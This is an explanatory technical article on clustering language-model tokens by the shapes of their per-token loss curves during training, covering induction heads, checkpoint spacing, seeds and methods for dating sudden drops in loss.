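# Clustering tokens by the shape of their loss curves during training

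## What a token's loss curve is and why one would cluster such curves

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 50,000 entries. Training repeats this over billions of tokens and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities.

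Researchers usually track training by plotting the average prediction error against time, and that curve falls smoothly. The error on a single token in a particular sentence often behaves differently. It may stay flat for thousands of training steps, drop within a short stretch, or climb again later. Some researchers therefore record the error on many individual tokens throughout training and group the tokens whose curves look alike. They hope each group corresponds to something the model has learned to do, but the groups might just contain tokens that are about equally common or equally hard to predict.

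### Loss, surprisal and checkpoints

A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it as the next token. If the model assigned a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If it assigned only 0.01, the loss is 4.61. With base-two logarithms, the loss is called surprisal and is measured in bits. The surprisals in these two examples are 1 bit and 6.64 bits, and each additional bit means that the model assigned half as much probability to the correct token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a surprisal of 15.6 bits on every token.

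The loss on most tokens cannot realistically fall to zero. After "The cat sat on the", several words are reasonable, and a good model divides its probability among them. A curve that levels off at 3 bits may therefore belong to a token that the model predicts as well as possible.

A token's loss curve is the sequence of its losses at different points in training. To measure it, a researcher runs the same text through each of several saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and records the loss on each token. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for a million tokens at 222 checkpoints in each of five models they trained from scratch.

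Those million items are tokens in context, meaning particular occurrences of a token together with the text before them. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the vocabulary item "sat" occurs twice. The first "sat" is hard to predict because many verbs could follow "The cat", while the second is easy for any model that can use the repetition. Averaging over all occurrences of "sat" would hide the difference between the two loss curves, and that difference is a clue to how the model makes its prediction.

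### How sudden drops disappear in an average

The losses of three hypothetical tokens, A, B and C, all fall from 8 bits to 2 with the same S-shaped drop. The curves differ only in timing, with the drops centred on steps 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000.

| Training step | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
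| 4,000 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| 6,000 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| 7,000 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 8,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 9,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Token A's loss falls by 4.6 bits between steps 2,000 and 4,000 and changes little before or after. The average falls steadily by one bit per thousand steps from step 3,000 to step 7,000. Someone who saw only the average could not tell whether three tokens dropped one after another or all three improved slowly together. Individual drops are even harder to see when there are more tokens and their timing varies more. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) illustrates this with a similar sum of S-curves. A large drop in a small share of tokens also barely changes the average. If one token in a thousand improves by 6 bits, the average falls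 by 0.006 bits.

The curves in the table follow a formula that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted to real tokens:

loss at step *t* = *b* + *d* × [1 − σ(*k*(*t* − *τ*))], with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *b* is the loss after the drop, *d* is the size of the drop and *k* sets how abrupt it is. The learning time *τ* is the step on which the drop centres. The flat stretches on either side are plateaus. (In the table *b* is 2, *d* is 6 and *k* is 2 per thousand steps.)

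There is good evidence that averaging can turn sharp drops into a smooth decline. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small tasks, each of which asks whether the number of ones among certain bits of a random string is odd. The loss on each task dropped sharply at a different time, but the weighted average declined smoothly, over a stretch 22.6 times as wide as the typical single drop.

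Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of real text, fitted the formula to each validation token's loss curve, and found that the average of the fitted curves closely matches the measured average loss. This match is weak evidence for sudden learning, because the formula with a small *k* also describes a slow slope, so good fits would reproduce the average either way. Their plots of single tokens are stronger evidence, since they show noisy curves with concentrated drops at widely different stages of training. However, the plots cover only examples with a strong signal, so they don't show how common such drops are.

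*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for caution. It compares losses on individual tokens across model sizes, rather than across training. Some tokens show a single sharp drop in loss, but most improve at several sizes.

### Mechanisms and the induction head

When the loss on a token drops, the weights have changed so that the network computes a better prediction. A mechanism is a part of that computation that produces a given kind of prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word similarly in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to mean the organisation of a model's internal activity that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components together with the connections that carry information between them.

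The best-known example is the induction head. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Many of these layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

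Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The prediction then comes about in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a different attention head copies to each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the final "cat". It gives most of its attention to the earlier position whose preceding token was also "cat", which is the position of "sat".
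3. The induction head copies what it finds there, and this raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

This procedure works equally well on a string of random tokens that occurs twice, so it doesn't depend on cats or on grammar. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use this behaviour to define an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A table of which words usually follow which could not predict the repeated string, because a random string has no usual continuation.

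The induction bump is the short stretch early in training when induction heads form, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. It appears as a small bump in the average loss curve, so the loss on many tokens must change at about the same time.

The same work includes loss curves for two tokens from the opening of *Harry Potter*. The loss on "leys", the last piece of "The Dursleys", falls sharply during the bump because the name has already appeared in the passage. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rises, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicts that name again. So one new mechanism can lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others, and a search for tokens that improve together will find only some of the tokens it affects.

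### Shared mechanism or shared frequency

Researchers found the signs of induction heads in the loss because they already had the mechanism in mind and knew to look at repeated text. In most studies of sudden learning, researchers likewise choose a skill in advance and measure it at every checkpoint, so they can't discover a skill that nobody thought of.

If a new mechanism forms within a short stretch of training, every token that depends on it should improve in that stretch, so those tokens should have similar loss curves. One could therefore cluster the curves first, then read the tokens in each cluster to work out what they share. Kangaslahti and colleagues call this a bottom-up approach. The whole method depends on their inference that examples whose losses change at the same time rely on the same breakthrough.

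The work of Michaud and colleagues gives a fairly clear idea of what a successful group might look like. They pursued the same goal, but grouped tokens by the weight changes that would improve each prediction instead of by loss curves. One of their groups consists of places where a numerical sequence goes up by one. The correct tokens differ from case to case, but the same rule predicts them all.

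The rival explanation for similar curves is that the tokens are equally common and equally hard to predict. A model learns common things before rare ones and easy things before hard ones, so such tokens will tend to improve at the same time, even if the model predicts them in unrelated ways. A term from chess and a term from chemistry could have nearly identical curves because the training text contains them equally often. In the models of Chang and colleagues, frequency accounts for about three quarters of the variation in when tokens were learned.

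The theory of Minniti and colleagues explains how such coincidences can arise. In their approximation, the time a network needs to learn a computation is proportional to the computation's complexity divided by the share of examples that require it. Suppose one computation has complexity 4 and is required by 2% of examples, and another has complexity 2 and is required by 1%. Both ratios are 200, so the network would learn the two computations at the same time and their tokens would fall in the same cluster. In the experiment with 64 equally complex tasks, more frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time (−1 would be a perfect ordering).

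The two explanations can therefore both be partly right. Frequency may determine when a mechanism forms, and the mechanism may determine which tokens' losses drop then. One wants to know whether a token's cluster gives any information about mechanism once its frequency and difficulty are known.

The predictions differ most clearly for tokens that share a mechanism but not a frequency. Suppose a common word and a rare surname each appear after the same token they followed earlier in the passage. If the induction head lets the model predict both, both losses should drop during the induction bump. If frequency governs the curves, the common word's loss should drop early, with those of other common words, and the surname's much later, with those of other rare ones. More generally, a cluster that reflects a mechanism should contain tokens of varied frequency that the model predicts in the same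 recognisable way. If clusters reflect only frequency, they should divide the tokens into frequency bands and disappear when one compares tokens of equal frequency.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. The repeated word and the repeated surname may both end up with a very low loss, and they could have improved together simply because both are easy to predict. One test is to compare them with tokens that reach the same final loss without any repetition in the text. The loss curves of these tokens should resemble those of the repeated ones if difficulty explains the similarity, and differ from them if a shared mechanism does. Switching off the induction heads would separate the two explanations more sharply, since it should damage the predictions that depend on those heads and leave equally easy predictions of other kinds mostly intact.

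A token's loss measures only how well the model predicted it, not how the model arrived at the prediction. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may reach the same surprisal on a token at two points in training by different strategies, for instance by using the token's frequency at first and the meaning of the passage later. A model can also use different strategies for two tokens that have the same loss at a single checkpoint.

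### The steps of the analysis

To cluster loss curves, a researcher samples tokens in context from text that the model did not train on and computes the loss on each token at every checkpoint. The researcher then describes the shape of each token's curve, including its plateaus, drops and any later rises, chooses a measure of distance between curves, and runs a clustering algorithm. The next step is to read the tokens in each cluster with their contexts and note what they seem to share. The researcher also checks whether frequency or difficulty would have produced the same groups, and repeats the analysis on a model trained from another random seed. For any cluster that passes both checks, the researcher looks for the mechanism inside the network and tests whether disabling it harms predictions in that cluster more than comparable predictions elsewhere.

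## Recording the losses: which tokens, checkpoints and runs

The data form a matrix. Each row is a token in context, each column is a checkpoint, and each entry is the loss on that token at that checkpoint, so a loss curve is one row read from left to right. A study with several runs has one matrix per run, with the same tokens in the same rows. The clustering algorithm uses only these numbers, so a better algorithm won't help if the losses on two tokens drop between the same two checkpoints, or if a fault in training shifts every row at once.

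### Choosing the tokens

The tokens should come from text that the model did not train on. A model can memorise training text, so the loss on a token may fall only because the model has seen that passage before. This is a risk in the runs of Chang and colleagues, whose models processed about 33 billion tokens from a training set of 5.1 billion, going through it more than six times. They took their tokens from the 20% of the text they had kept out of training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, searched the training corpora for each test sentence and dropped any that appeared there.

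The researcher next chooses how many tokens to take from each sequence (the stretch of text that the model processes at once). Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their curves are not independent evidence. For example, if a web page prints the same recipe twice, a model can predict nearly every token of the second copy by copying from the first. If the researcher records all of those tokens, that one page may contribute a hundred similar curves and produce a cluster by itself.

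Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem by taking 10,000 tokens, each from a different sequence. Chang and colleagues took ten tokens from each of 100,000 sequences, a million in total. Their sequences are 128 tokens long, so the sampled tokens are about 13 positions apart on average.

Taking several tokens from each sequence saves computing time, because a transformer computes the loss at every position of a sequence in one pass. Chang and colleagues' figures imply that recording the losses took roughly 120 of their 2,220 GPU hours, and training took the rest. Recording the losses of a million tokens from a million different sequences would have taken about 1,200 GPU hours.

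A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how much information is lost by taking several tokens from the same sequence. With *m* tokens per sequence and an average correlation *ρ* between tokens from the same sequence, *n* tokens carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* were 0.1, the million tokens would be equivalent to about 526,000 independent tokens, compared with the 100,000 that one token per sequence would give for the same computing time. Ten per sequence therefore seems a good choice, as long as the researcher counts the distinct sequences in each cluster and keeps all tokens from a sequence in the same half when splitting the data to check a result.

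The total number of tokens sampled matters most for rare mechanisms. If one token in a thousand depends on a mechanism, a sample of 10,000 tokens contains about ten such tokens, probably too few to form a visible cluster. A sample of a million contains about a thousand of them.

Filters can also remove the tokens of interest. Michaelov and colleagues took one word from each sentence, the fifth or later, and kept only words that are a single token for every model they compared. They also excluded sentences with a capital letter anywhere but at the start. These rules suit their comparison of different models but would hamper a search for induction heads, because they remove most names and a single sentence rarely repeats anything. Short sequences have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found tokens that a model predicts well only with more than 256 tokens of context, so 128-token sequences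 are too short for studying how a model learns them.

### Spacing the checkpoints

A researcher can't locate a drop more precisely than the gap between two checkpoints. The hypothetical tokens A, B and C from the previous section have losses that drop around steps 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000. With checkpoints only at steps 0 and 10,000, the recorded losses for all three would be 8.0 and 2.0. The algorithm would put the tokens in one cluster, and someone might conclude that a single mechanism lowered all three losses. The researcher also couldn't tell whether each drop was sudden or took the whole 10,000 steps.

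Equal gaps make poor use of a limited number of checkpoints. Spread evenly over a million steps, 222 checkpoints would be about 4,500 steps apart. Chang and colleagues' models most resembled a simple table of token frequencies around step 1,000, so the first checkpoint after the start would have come too late to capture that stage. Doubling the step each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) covers the start well but leaves no checkpoints between steps 524,288 and 1,048,576.

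Chang and colleagues chose a schedule in between. They trained five models of 124 million parameters for a million steps each, and let the gap between checkpoints grow in proportion to the steps already completed, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end:

gap at step *t* = 100 + 0.0249 × *t*

Solving for the position of the *n*-th checkpoint gives

step(*n*) = 4,016 × (e^(0.0249*n*) − 1)

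The first checkpoints fall at steps 0, 101 and 205, and the last at step 981,536.

| Training step | Gap between checkpoints | Checkpoints so far, without step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 349 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 2,590 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 221 |

Late in training the gap is about 2.5% of the current step, so the schedule locates early and late drops with similar relative precision. It also puts 59% of the columns after step 0 in the first tenth of training, so a distance that simply adds up differences over columns will give that tenth more than half the weight.

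It is best to have several checkpoints within a drop, because with only one on either side it is hard to tell a lasting drop from a fluctuation. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* follows individual validation tokens through several training runs and describes their loss curves as highly varied and often noisy.

Large swings can also occur between checkpoints late in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model simple sums after examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The model solved 81% of the sums after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Without the middle checkpoint, its accuracy would have looked almost unchanged. They also found that one further training step barely alters the model's answers, so an odd value at a single checkpoint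 may not be momentary noise.

### The size of the data

Recording the loss on a million tokens at 222 checkpoints gives 222 million values per run, or 1.11 billion across five runs. At four bytes each, they take about 4.4 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

The checkpoints are much larger. One copy of a 124-million-parameter model takes about 0.5 GB at the same precision, so all 1,110 copies need about 550 GB. A researcher could record the losses during training and delete the weights, but could not later look for a mechanism inside the network.

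Saving a probability for each of 50,000 vocabulary items at every entry would take about 220 terabytes. Saving one or two extra numbers per entry is more practical. The ID of the model's most likely token is a good candidate, because it shows what replaced the correct token when the loss rises. Each row also needs its token, sequence and position, so that someone can read the clusters later.

### Why one run is not enough

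A loss curve from a single run reflects both changes that would happen in any run and accidents of that run. A second run from another random seed lets the researcher check whether the same token's loss drops at about the same point. The second run should also use a different order of training text, as Chang and colleagues' runs did. Otherwise, an unusual batch could change the loss on the same tokens at the same step in both runs.

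Two runs are the minimum, but more are useful because when two runs disagree, we can't tell which is unusual. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) had ten runs at each of five model sizes. They found two runs whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, both among the models with 410 million parameters.

Models that look like separate runs may not be independent. *Pythia*, which introduced the suite that van der Wal and colleagues extended, trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, so an odd batch would reach all of them at the same step.

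### Learning-rate changes and loss spikes

Many loss curves can move at once without the model learning a new mechanism. One cause is a change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Most schedules raise the learning rate during warm-up and lower it later. While it is high, the weights keep overshooting good values. As it falls, they overshoot less, and the loss on many tokens can drop together.

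A loss spike is a sudden rise in the average loss, usually followed by a recovery. The two outlying runs in van der Wal and colleagues' study were also the only ones with spikes. In one of Chang and colleagues' runs, the loss rose slightly for a while near step 500,000, and its correlation with the other runs' losses dipped.

A loss spike at a single checkpoint can make unrelated curves look similar. Suppose the losses of two tokens stay flat for 50 checkpoints, apart from independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The correlation between their curves is about zero. If a spike adds 1 bit to both losses at one checkpoint, the expected correlation rises to about 0.66. An algorithm that groups curves by correlation would then group tokens that have only the spike in common.

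A second run usually reveals a spike, because the spike is unlikely to recur at the same step. Detecting an effect of the learning rate requires a run with a different schedule, since all the runs in a study normally follow the same one. *Model Card for OLMo-2-1B-Decayed-Early* (sbordt) describes a suitable model, made by taking an open model at step 90,000 and lowering its learning rate to zero over the next 10,000 steps. Tokens that improve in this version but not in the ordinary run over the same steps are probably responding to the learning rate.

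A change of training data can have the same effect. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains its open OLMo models in a main stage, mostly on web text, and then on a smaller set of selected text. The loss on many tokens may fall at the switch because the new text resembles the text those tokens come from. For this reason, Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the main stage.

Faulty checkpoints are another problem. Michaelov and colleagues left out one seed of an older model suite because of a known fault, and found an outlying checkpoint at step 256,000 in another. They also ran the Pythia models at 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit precision used in training.

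Computing the share of tokens whose loss fell between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints catches most of these cases. When nearly all tokens move the same way, it helps to compare the step with the learning-rate schedule, the data schedule and the average loss. A new induction head should mainly affect tokens whose context contains a repetition, while an artefact is more likely to move tokens of every kind. Subtracting the average curve from every row to remove shared movement makes a token on a plateau appear to get worse whenever the average improves.

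### Public checkpoints and curves

Anyone who can't train a model can use public checkpoints, though most suites have few from the induction bump, which occurs between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Chang and colleagues' schedule has 27 checkpoints in that range. The counts below assume that the bump occurs after the same number of tokens in every model, which may not hold if batch sizes differ.

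| Resource | Independent runs | Checkpoints | Tokens per step | Coverage of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 10 at each of five sizes up to 410M parameters, 1 at larger sizes | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | 2.1 million | 1 checkpoint, at step 2,000 |
| Open-GPT2 | 5 at each of two sizes | About 600 over 400,000 steps | 0.5 million | About 7 if evenly spaced |
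| OLMo 2 1B, early training | 1 | Every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps | 2.1 million | 1 checkpoint, at step 2,000 |
| Parc | 6 for each of three architectures | 73 over 4,000 steps | 0.5 million | None, as training ends at 2.1 billion |

Pythia's dense early checkpoints stop at step 512, but induction heads form near step 1,000, according to Van der Wal and colleagues. They also cite work that finds several other kinds of specialised attention head forming between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Only five checkpoints cover that range, so tokens that depend on different heads could easily have the same curve. Pythia is much better for checking whether a result holds across seeds and model sizes.

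Open-GPT2, an older set of models that Michaelov and colleagues reused, is probably the best public choice for studying early drops in loss. Its checkpoints are about 670 steps apart on average but closer together at the start, where they include steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100. The faulty seed mentioned above belongs to the larger of its two model sizes.

Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a rerun from the official model's starting weights, so it doesn't count as a second seed. The two runs have checkpoints in common only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Because the runs are not identical, anyone joining them into one long curve should first compare the losses at those steps.

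Michaelov and colleagues trained the Parc models themselves. For each seed, they trained a transformer and two models with other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text, in the same order and with the same tokenization. They saved a checkpoint every 55 steps on average, which is often enough to study very early learning, but training may end before induction heads form.

OLMo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss open model, also come with intermediate checkpoints and their training data. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints in Wen and colleagues' example are 20 billion tokens apart, eight times the width of the induction bump. Anyone using either model to study early learning should first check that the available checkpoints cover the first few thousand steps.

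Readers who only want to practice clustering can use the matrix of a million token loss curves that Wang and colleagues released from their 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the code for their S-curve fits. Their learning rate rises for the first 10% of training and then stays constant, so learning-rate decay can't cause a late drop in loss. The paper doesn't give the checkpoint spacing, so users will need to check it in the file. The release contains only losses and code, so it can't be used to test a mechanism inside the network. A study of early mechanisms may need its own training run. Chang and colleagues' 124-million-parameter models each took about two and a half weeks to train on a single workstation GPU.

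## Describing drops and plateaus

With 222 checkpoints, each token has a loss curve of 222 noisy numbers. Tokens are easier to compare using a few numbers that describe when the loss dropped, how far, and how abruptly. Researchers get these numbers by fitting an S-curve, or by finding the step where the curve passes a halfway mark or the point where it bends most.

These methods can give quite different results for the same token. The table shows a hypothetical token in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000, so its loss starts at 15.6 bits. Within 1,000 steps the model learns how common the token is, and the loss falls to about 10 bits. It stays there until about step 4,000 and then drops to about 3 bits.

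| Training step | Loss (bits) | Smoothed loss | Sigmoid fit | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 10.0 | – |
| 2,000 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| 3,000 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.9 | −1.0 |
| 4,000 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 | −3.3 |
| 5,000 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.7 | −2.9 |
| 6,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 7,000 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 8,000 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
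| 9,000 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 11,000 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – |
| 12,000 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | – |

### Age of acquisition

Chang and colleagues define a token's age of acquisition as the step at which its smoothed curve first passes this mark:

halfway mark = (surprisal at chance + minimum of the smoothed curve) / 2

They record the logarithm of the step. Smoothing is needed because a single noisy value could cross the mark too early. Two of them had previously fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the average over all occurrences of a word. Curves for single tokens are less stable and can have both peaks and dips, so they switched to a generalized additive model (GAM). Their GAM is a smoothed chain of 25 straight segments, which can follow several falls and rises. Thirteen checkpoints are too few for 25 segments, so the table uses the average of each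 loss and its two neighbours.

In the example, the minimum is 3.0 bits, which puts the halfway mark at 9.3. The smoothed loss is 9.4 at step 4,000 and 8.3 at step 5,000, so the age of acquisition is about 4,100 steps. The drop is just beginning then, because the mark is just below the 10-bit plateau. If the plateau were one bit lower, the smoothed loss would pass the mark during the initial fall. The age of acquisition would then be about 1,900 steps, although the main drop would still come around step 6,000.

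The same thing happens to every token whose plateau lies below its halfway mark. If a word makes up one token in 200 of the training text, a model that predicts from token frequency alone gives it a surprisal of 7.6 bits. The halfway mark can't be lower than 7.8 bits, which is half of 15.6, so nearly every occurrence of the word gets a very early age of acquisition, including those that the model learns to predict well only much later, for instance by copying from earlier in the passage. Part of the link between frequency and age of acquisition therefore comes from how age of acquisition is defined.

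A token that the model never learns can seem to be among the earliest learned. Suppose the surprisal of a very improbable token dips from 15.6 to 14.9 bits and then climbs to 18. The halfway mark of the dip is 15.25 bits, and the curve passes it within the first few hundred steps.

Chang and colleagues found real cases of this among the 122 tokens that were both in the earliest 1% by age of acquisition and in the least probable 1% given the previous four tokens. Of these, 89% reached their lowest surprisal within the first 1,000 steps, then rose and fluctuated by more than 2.5 bits, and 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%, or about 0.8 bits. The artefact may also explain the study's odd finding that tokens with a higher probability given the previous four were learned slightly later.

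The 122 tokens are only about 1% of the 10,000 earliest, so they don't discredit the early group as a whole. An easy fix is to require a minimum improvement over chance, say two bits, before assigning an age of acquisition, and to put tokens that fall short in a separate group.

### Fitting a sigmoid

The S-curve formula from the first section describes a drop with four numbers: the final loss *b*, the drop size *d*, the sharpness *k* and the learning time *τ*. A fitting routine adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between the curve and the measured losses.

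For the example, a fit to all checkpoints except step 0 gives *b* = 3.0 bits, *d* = 7.1 bits, *k* = 1.4 per thousand steps and *τ* = 6,000. The fit leaves out step 0 because a single sigmoid has only one drop, and this token's loss also drops between steps 0 and 1,000. The middle 80% of a sigmoid drop takes 4.4/*k*, or about 3,100 steps here. If the plateau were one bit lower, the age of acquisition would change, but the learning time would still be 6,000.

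A token with two later drops is harder to describe. If its loss falls from 10 bits to 6 around step 3,000 and from 6 to 2 around step 9,000, a single sigmoid fitted to steps 0 to 12,000 will centre on step 6,000. The loss is flat at that point, but a clustering algorithm that uses learning times will group the token with others whose losses drop there. Plotting the difference between the fit and the measured losses shows such cases, and a second sigmoid can then describe the second drop.

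Some tokens have no usable learning time. If the loss barely changes, *d* is close to zero and *τ* could be almost anything. If the drop comes before the first checkpoint or after the last, *τ* is an extrapolation. This can affect a large share of the data. Wang and colleagues trained two models on synthetic arithmetic problems, with different mixtures of easy and hard ones, and compared the learning times of 10,000 test problems. Only 5,955 had a drop between the first and last checkpoints in both runs. The two models learned these problems in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87, but the agreement was weaker for problems learned late.

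A sensible rule is to accept a learning time only if the drop is several times larger than the noise and the curve has at least a short plateau before and after the drop. Wang and colleagues also allow a negative *d* in their fits, for tokens whose loss rises.

### The point of greatest acceleration

The remaining method needs no fitted curve. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, compare the change over a window after each step with the change over an equal window before it:

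acceleration at step *t* = [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here *f* is the quantity of interest and Δ is the length of the window. The step with the highest value is taken as the break. If no checkpoint exists at the required distance, the value is estimated from the available ones, so the method also works with unevenly spaced checkpoints.

Chen and colleagues used the measure on BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT's average loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. They applied the measure to two scores that rise during training and found two separate breaks within this single drop. At the first break, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, and at the second, the model began to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

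The acceleration of a rising score is highest when the score starts to rise sharply. For a falling loss, acceleration is most negative where the drop begins and most positive where it ends. Kangaslahti and colleagues apply the same formula to losses and describe the result as the start of a breakthrough, but the formula as printed gives the end. The start can be found by taking the lowest acceleration instead, or by putting a minus sign in front of the loss.

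The last column of the table uses a window of 2,000 steps. Its lowest value, −3.3 at step 4,000, marks the start of the drop, and the value of 3.0 at step 7,000 marks the end. But the highest value in the column is 5.8 at step 2,000, where the initial fall from chance levels off, so applying the printed formula to the whole curve would miss the main drop.

The sign can also affect which drops count as late. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough in a group of tokens hidden if the tokens' breaks come, on average, after step 1,000, by which point the average loss on their arithmetic task had levelled off. A drop from step 950 to step 1,050 would pass this test if the break marked its end, but not if it marked its start.

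The measure is sensitive to noise because it combines three noisy losses and counts the middle one twice. If the noise at each checkpoint is independent with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the noise in the acceleration has a standard deviation of about 0.5 bits. Across 200 checkpoints, a curve that is flat apart from this noise will usually have an acceleration beyond 1 bit somewhere, and the method will report a break there. In the example, the fitted sigmoid bends most at steps 5,100 and 6,900, so noise and the coarse spacing of checkpoints have moved the estimated start by about 1,000 steps.

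A window about as long as the drop works best. A shorter window covers only part of the drop, so with a window of 1,000 steps, the lowest value in the example would be only −1.1. A much longer window gives almost the same value at many neighbouring checkpoints, so noise determines which of them is lowest.

The three methods place the same drop at step 4,100 (age of acquisition), step 6,000 (learning time) and step 4,000 (start by acceleration). None is wrong, but a researcher shouldn't mix them in one analysis. Learning time is probably the best choice for tokens with one clear drop. The start of the drop is more useful for checking whether the loss begins to fall when a particular mechanism forms.

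### Do all drops have the same shape?

Wang and colleagues argue that tokens differ mainly in when their losses drop and much less in how they drop. If so, most of a loss curve is redundant for clustering.

They define a token's learning pulse as the rate at which its fitted sigmoid falls:

pulse at step *t* = *d* × *k* × σ(*z*) × (1 − σ(*z*)), with *z* = *k*(*t* − *τ*)

The pulse is a symmetrical bell centred on the learning time. A larger drop makes it taller, and a sharper one makes it taller and narrower. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the learning times had a heavy-tailed distribution, with losses dropping early on many tokens but much later on others.

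To test how much the individual shapes matter, they replaced each token's pulse with the same average pulse, placed at that token's own learning time, and added up the pulses. The total closely matched the rate at which the measured average loss fell.

This would explain why the average loss follows a power law, a curve that falls by the same percentage whenever training doubles. If each drop is short compared with the whole run, the loss that training has yet to remove at step *t* is roughly proportional to the share of tokens with learning times after *t*. If that share is proportional to *t*^(−0.3), doubling the training steps reduces both the share and the remaining removable loss to about 81% of their previous values.

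The pulses also look alike across kinds of text. Each data domain's pulse has a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average pulse once both have the same centre, where 1 would mean identical shapes.

An experiment on the synthetic arithmetic task supports treating timing separately from shape. Wang and colleagues resumed training with more examples whose learning times came shortly after the current step. Losses on similar test problems dropped earlier, but the heights of their pulses did not change consistently.

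If loss curves differed only in when the loss drops, clustering them would just group tokens by learning time. Learning times in a heavy-tailed distribution need not have gaps, so the boundaries between clusters could be arbitrary. Clustering also could not distinguish two mechanisms that formed at the same time. Since learning time varies with frequency, domain and the length of context needed, the tokens in a cluster might have only similar difficulty in common.

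However, the figure of 0.999 is much weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the comparison tests only one of the four numbers in the fit, the sharpness. Aligning the pulses removes the learning time. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on height, so a drop of 1 bit and a drop of 8 bits can have a similarity of 1. The final loss doesn't affect the pulse.

Wang and colleagues do not state whether they computed the compared pulses from the fits or from the raw losses. The fits seem more likely, since they define a pulse using the fitted sigmoid. In that case, every pulse would be a symmetrical bell, even if the loss fell slowly or in two drops, and part of the similarity between pulses would come from the sigmoid rather than the losses.

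The sigmoid form doesn't explain all of it, though. Two sigmoid pulses with the same centre have a cosine similarity of 0.91 if one is twice as sharp as the other, and 0.72 if it is four times as sharp. They reach 0.999 only if their sharpness differs by less than about 7%. Individual tokens are very unlikely to be that uniform, and Wang and colleagues saw sharpness vary from token to token on the synthetic data, so the figure almost certainly comes from comparing average pulses.

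Two domains can have nearly identical average pulses even when the tokens within each domain differ. Suppose the loss drops gently for half the tokens in one domain and drops by the same amount but four times as sharply for the other half, while in a second domain the split is 55 to 45. The average pulses of the two domains have a cosine similarity of 0.999, even though a gentle and a sharp pulse within either domain have a similarity of only 0.72.

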